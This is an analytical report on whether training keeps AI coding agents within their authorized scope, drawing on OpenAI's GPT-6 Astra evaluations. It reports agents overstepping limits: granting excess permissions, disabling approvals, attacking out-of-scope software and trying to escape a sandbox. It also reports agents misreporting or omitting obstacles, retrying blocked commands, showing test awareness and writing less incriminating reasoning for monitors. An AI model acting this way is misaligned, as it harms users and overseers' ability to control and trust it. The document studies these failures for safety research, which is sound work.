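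The difference matters because a suppressed habit should be easier to restore. Yang and colleagues added to the outcome reward a penalty that grew as the model's internal representation of a query moved in the harmful direction. Within 200 training steps, search safety returned to the level of the instruction-tuned models, with no loss of accuracy on the questions. The penalty added only 0.3% to computing time and required no harmful prompts during training, although the researchers had used 600 harmful instructions to extract the direction beforehand. To do the same for overreach, a developer would need to find out whether the model represents unrequested work consistently, which can't be assumed.

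The drift penalty, which holds the model near its starting point, offers another explanation, this time for why habits survive. Cho and colleagues derive the best possible model under an outcome reward with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$. For an agent that can either take an optional step or skip it, their result reduces to

$$\frac{p^{*}}{1-p^{*}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta q/\beta}$$

where $p$ is how often the agent took the step before training, $p^{*}$ is how often it does so at the end, and $\Delta q$ is how much the step raises the pass rate. Suppose that preference training has reduced the step to one run in five, and that it raises the pass rate from 60% to 65%.

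| Strength of the drift penalty ($\beta$) | Runs with the optional step after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.001 | Over 99.9% |

The penalty can preserve restraint, but only if it is strong. Cho and colleagues set it to 0.001 for their larger model, which would hardly restrain anything if training converged. Real training stops long before that, and theirs used early stopping, so the figures in the table are limits and don't predict the results of actual runs. Many developers drop the penalty in long outcome-reward runs, and the penalty didn't stop the cheating in the number-puzzle experiment.

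The drift penalty also keeps the agent close to whatever model the developer chooses as the starting point. In Plaut's second stage, that was the safety-trained model, so the penalty protected the safety training. If it had been the original model, the penalty would have pushed the agent back towards acting at the first opportunity.

If the step doesn't affect the result, $\Delta q$ is zero and the formula gives $p^{*} = p$ for any $\beta$. This is the third explanation, that outcome training leaves untested behavior unchanged because it doesn't affect the reward. Cho and colleagues state the general version, that safety doesn't change if the kinds of response that succeed are as safe as the others. This condition roughly holds for harmful requests when the training set consists of mathematics problems, and it probably explains more of their result than the drift penalty does. It didn't hold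 for the search models, whose safe habit of rephrasing made answers harder to find.

Alparslan and colleagues found that Olmo 3 gave fewer responses with instrumental reasoning after outcome training, and neither the drift penalty nor the lack of a push explains this decrease.

### How far refusals can stand in for doing less

Most of this evidence is about refusing harmful requests, and none of it measures how much work an agent does. Anthropic's finding concerns misaligned behavior, Cho and colleagues counted harmful answers to single prompts, and Yang and colleagues scored harmful searches. None of these tests would count it as a failure if an agent upgraded a library nobody mentioned.

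Refusals are also easier to preserve through training than restraint. Outcome-reward training sets contain few harmful requests, so training rarely rewards a model for complying with one. Coding tasks, however, give an agent chances to edit too much or try again, and the reward may favor doing so. Refusals mostly survive training on mathematics, but this is weak evidence about whether an agent will keep its edits small after training on code.

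The search experiment is a better guide because the safe habit competed with the reward on the training tasks themselves. If agent tasks work the same way, restraint would fade fastest where it lowers the pass rate, as when the model stops after one failed attempt, and more slowly where it doesn't affect the pass rate, as when the model leaves a working parser alone. But in some of the code-repair studies, edits grew under outcome rewards even though smaller edits passed just as often by the end, which makes this prediction less certain.

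Plaut's study measures something close to overreach, and its 84% is the best published evidence that restraint can last. But the model learned that restraint from agent tasks rather than chat, the later training stage used preference pairs rather than outcome rewards, and both stages drew on the same 72 training tasks. Training an agent on a large collection of coding tasks, each with a hidden test suite, would put much more pressure on any restraint it had learned from preference data.

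## What developers report about models trained on both signals

Companies that sell coding agents train them under that kind of pressure, though they publish more about the results than about the rewards. OpenAI's disclosures from the second half of 2026 cover one model that overreached much less than its predecessor and a later one that did worse. The first, GPT-6 Astra, came out on 3 September 2026 and replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's strongest model.

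### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI has given only an outline of how it made Astra more restrained. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, including changes in pretraining and "more careful and consistent grading" during reinforcement learning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also credits the mix of pretraining data and the grading, and reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope.

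OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, contains the most specific statement about what the graders penalized. Training penalizes "cheating and unauthorized actions" that come up during other tasks. OpenAI also trains Astra on worked examples of its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave, and on using common sense when acting for someone. It trains Astra to take care over consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which specifies when the agent must stop and get the user's approval.

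So Astra's training included something like the penalty $O$ from the worked examples, alongside rewards for solving tasks. OpenAI doesn't identify the judge or state how large the penalty was. It also doesn't say whether it subtracted the penalty from the task reward or used it to cancel the reward. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. That could mean that AI graders scored the runs, or that models watched the training for problems or wrote examples.

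### Risky actions in office software

OpenAI's headline figure comes from a computer-use test in which the agent works in realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, and included similar-looking files and records. A run counts against the agent if it ends in an unwanted outcome, such as an unapproved purchase.

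OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the rate fell from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra. The system card gives 18.8% and 3.4% for what appears to be the same kind of test. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it notes that it uses a simpler set-up when comparing its models with other companies' and that this can change the error rates.

| Set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
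|---|---|---|
| Announcement, no extra safeguards | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Announcement, with Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| System card, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| System card, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Auto-review is a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, in which a second model checks certain commands and blocks those it considers unsafe. Adding it to Sol removed about 80% of the unwanted outcomes, while replacing Sol with Astra and adding nothing removed about 89%. The check did nearly as much as a new generation of model, which supports people who stress the harness. But the policy and the check made much less difference to Astra, which suggests that it had already learned most of what they enforce.

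Without the confirmation policy, unauthorized transactions fell the most, from 38.0% to 6.8%. Messages sent to outsiders without permission fell from 12.9% to 1.7%, and data leaks from 14.1% to 4.3%. Destructive actions were rare even for Sol, at 2.9%, and Astra took none. These are all harmful kinds of overreach, so an agent that reformatted a whole spreadsheet when the user asked for one corrected cell would probably do well on this test.

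Every task also has a safe way to finish, so even a small penalty favors staying in scope. The test therefore provides little evidence about the harder case, where overreaching is the only way to finish or makes finishing much more likely.

OpenAI ran three of Anthropic's models on the same test. Claude Fable 5 had an unwanted outcome in 18.3% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5%, and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5%. Anthropic's rate also roughly halved from one Fable model to the next. The gap between the two companies means little, because OpenAI designed the test and, as it acknowledges, each company's tools and safeguards work differently.

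### Replaying real coding work

OpenAI's other main figure comes from its own employees' use of Codex. The company took 54,218 past tasks, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Sol and Astra each produce a new final turn in the real harness. A language model simulated the tools and could run code in a rebuilt copy of the workspace. To check how realistic this was, OpenAI asked another model to pick the real run from a pair, and it picked the simulated Astra run 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would be picked about half the time.

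An automated monitor then rated the severity of each final turn from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's interests, and neither model received that rating.

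| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

The gap between 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra is too large to be chance. Sol had about one serious flag in 740 tasks, and Astra had about one in 1,600. Milder flags are far more common, at about one task in seven even for Astra, but they mostly concern overstated confidence and exaggerated success, so they reflect honesty more than footprint.

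OpenAI attributes most of the bad behavior in coding to eagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively, so that the agent assumes it may do anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden. Astra still has both habits to some degree. In one flagged case, a user asked it to set up an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix the tests and merge the changes when they were ready. Astra gave the helper every available permission across the chat, source-control and task systems, and turned off the approval step for individual actions. The helper worked and would have passed a unit test, but it had far more access than it needed.

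The true improvement may be smaller than 53%. The monitor judged misbehavior from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If Astra overreached just as often but wrote less about it, the flags would still fall. This can't explain the whole drop, since an unauthorized deletion is visible in the agent's actions, but it matters more for subtler cases. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags, though excluding them doesn't account for awareness that is missing from the written reasoning.

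The simulation also covers only the last turn of each task, so it misses most of the footprint of a long session.

### Blocked tasks and long sessions

OpenAI also tests whether agents keep going when something goes wrong. In one test, Auto-review refuses a command, and the agent has to stop or find a safer alternative. In another, the agent meets a barrier in its environment, such as an access-denied error or a content policy. The third test gives the agent extremely hard hacking exercises and plants an unauthorized shortcut nearby. The table shows how often each model tried to get around the limit at its highest reasoning setting.

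| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal by Auto-review | 5% | 0% |
| After a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Planted shortcut near a hard exercise | 55.4% | 0% |

In the first test, nearly all of Sol's failures were retries of much the same command. The second test is the most informative, because Astra failed almost one time in five even though the barriers were mostly low-stakes. Sol's 64% is also striking because Chen and colleagues found that Sol never used up its steps on tasks that needed outside help. An agent can evidently try one improper workaround and then give up, so counting wasted steps would miss most of the failures found in OpenAI's test.

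OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so they can't have been part of the model's training. It designed the third after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. The company says it didn't create training tasks to match that test, and it takes the result as evidence that the effect of penalties for unauthorized actions elsewhere carried over. It also cautions that a zero on two planted services doesn't show that Astra would stay within every limit. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that these exercises were impossible on purpose, which makes the zero a little less reassuring.

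The restraint doesn't seem to have made Astra worse at finishing tasks. It solved 1.3% of the hard exercises legitimately, compared with 0.3% for Sol in a later version of the test. It scored 63.9% to Sol's 42.7% on OpenAI's internal database migration tasks, and 57.9% to 37.3% on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 coding test. That resembles the code-repair results. But Astra's training effort was also much larger, and it might have finished even more tasks without the penalty. Measuring the penalty's effect would require a version of Astra trained without it.

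Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute point the other way. The institute tested Astra in simulated security exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of the increase may come from Astra's greater hacking skill. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the institute couldn't rule out that Astra acted this way because it suspected a simulation.

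In results OpenAI published from the same evaluation, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often asked for permission first, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The large effect of wording fits the habit OpenAI describes in coding of treating whatever isn't forbidden as allowed. The independent overreach benchmarks also found that stating the scope helps.

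OpenAI later tested Astra in dots, a harness for agents that run continuously and take on new work by themselves. The agent worked around warnings about as often with a year of simulated time (15.0%) as with four minutes (17.2%). Moderate scope violations, such as an unrequested edit to a shared document, did increase with the number of tasks, from 8.6% of runs with seven tasks to 19.7% with twelve. Each of these runs had a first task, some related tasks and a final one, and the limits often changed along the way without the user saying so explicitly.

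If every task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to only about 14%. The actual increase was larger, which suggests that old permissions and leftover context accumulate, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, so chance could account for some of the excess. None of the runs had a severe breach. Still, of OpenAI's tests, this one comes closest to ordinary overreach, and its rates are much higher than those in the single-turn simulation.

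### The shelved successor

Later the same month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a model that was better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, but worse at staying within its authorization. It would carry on without asking the user, sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, and was less reliable at explaining what it had done.

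Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends reports that Jain also said it remains hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

The worked example of combined rewards predicts this pattern when training puts more weight on finishing, or moves to harder tasks, while the penalty stays the same. But OpenAI hasn't published the rates for GPT-6.1 Astra or said that it changed the reward, and it was still planning to investigate the cause when it shelved the model. A weakened penalty, a judge that the model learned to satisfy, or something in the training tasks could produce the same symptoms.

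OpenAI had run into a similar problem before. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, describes an internal model that the company trained to work alone for very long periods without giving up. The model also persisted in trying to get around the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. The account doesn't identify the reward that taught the persistence, but it is good evidence that training an agent to persist can make it more persistent than the developer wanted.

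According to Reuters, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its agents working on internal coding tasks had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safeguards, and that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior.

By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of agent work. So whatever went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did not recur in these later models, or at least did not show up in the tests.

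However, the two new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. If a training signal depends on what the agent tells people, these omissions put more judges in the position of the one in the leap-year example, who read only the closing messages.

### Tracing the improvement to a signal

The fall in overreach from Sol to Astra is good evidence that a developer can train against overreach in a large commercial agent while also training it to finish difficult work. It is much weaker evidence about which signal caused the fall.

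Written rules are a strong candidate for explaining Astra's footprint, because OpenAI says it trains its models on the Model Spec and on a confirmation policy. AI graders are another, because other models helped supervise Astra. Human comparisons may have shaped the rules, trained the graders or provided a separate reward, but OpenAI's outline is also compatible with their having hardly any effect on the footprint. Pretraining data changed too, though neither side of the argument about rewards would expect that to matter much.

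A simpler possibility is that Astra understands requests better. An agent that can work out what a user wants will make fewer unwanted purchases even if its grading stays the same. Results from smaller models in the same family partly test this explanation. GPT-6 Sol received 42 serious flags on 50,319 replayed coding tasks, 36% fewer than the 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models had broadly the same hacking ability. This makes greater capability a less convincing explanation, at least for that drop. On the warnings test, GPT-6 Sol improved only modestly while the even smaller GPT-6 Luna improved a lot, so neither size nor a shared training recipe explains the whole pattern.

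Written rules can also change what counts as overreach. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, describes how OpenAI moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. A user could now explicitly tell an agent not to worry about side effects. If OpenAI's graders apply the current rules, an agent's footprint could grow in those cases even if user preferences and the number of tasks it completes stay the same.

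OpenAI also still relies partly on prompts to limit what Astra does. For one coding benchmark, it gave the model a message similar to part of its standard Codex instructions, which included "Avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity." The company wouldn't need that line if training had already prevented such behavior. OpenAI's published safety figures leave out this kind of harmless but tiresome overreach, so the penalty on unauthorized actions may never have applied to it.

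The results also call for caution because OpenAI tested its own model. It chose the tasks, wrote the categories and trained the model being monitored, and it describes the computer-use tasks as adversarially selected to provoke misbehavior. If it picked tasks that older models had failed, the older models' misbehavior rates would be too high and some of the improvement would come from the selection. Outside testers have had limited opportunities to check. Apollo Research, a safety organization, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% to 50.6% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehavior under those conditions weren't substantial evidence either way.

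Outside access has begun to widen. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work from a secure on-site environment to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Such assessors could check whether the reported flags and failure rates are accurate, but they would also need the training rewards to trace those results to a training signal.
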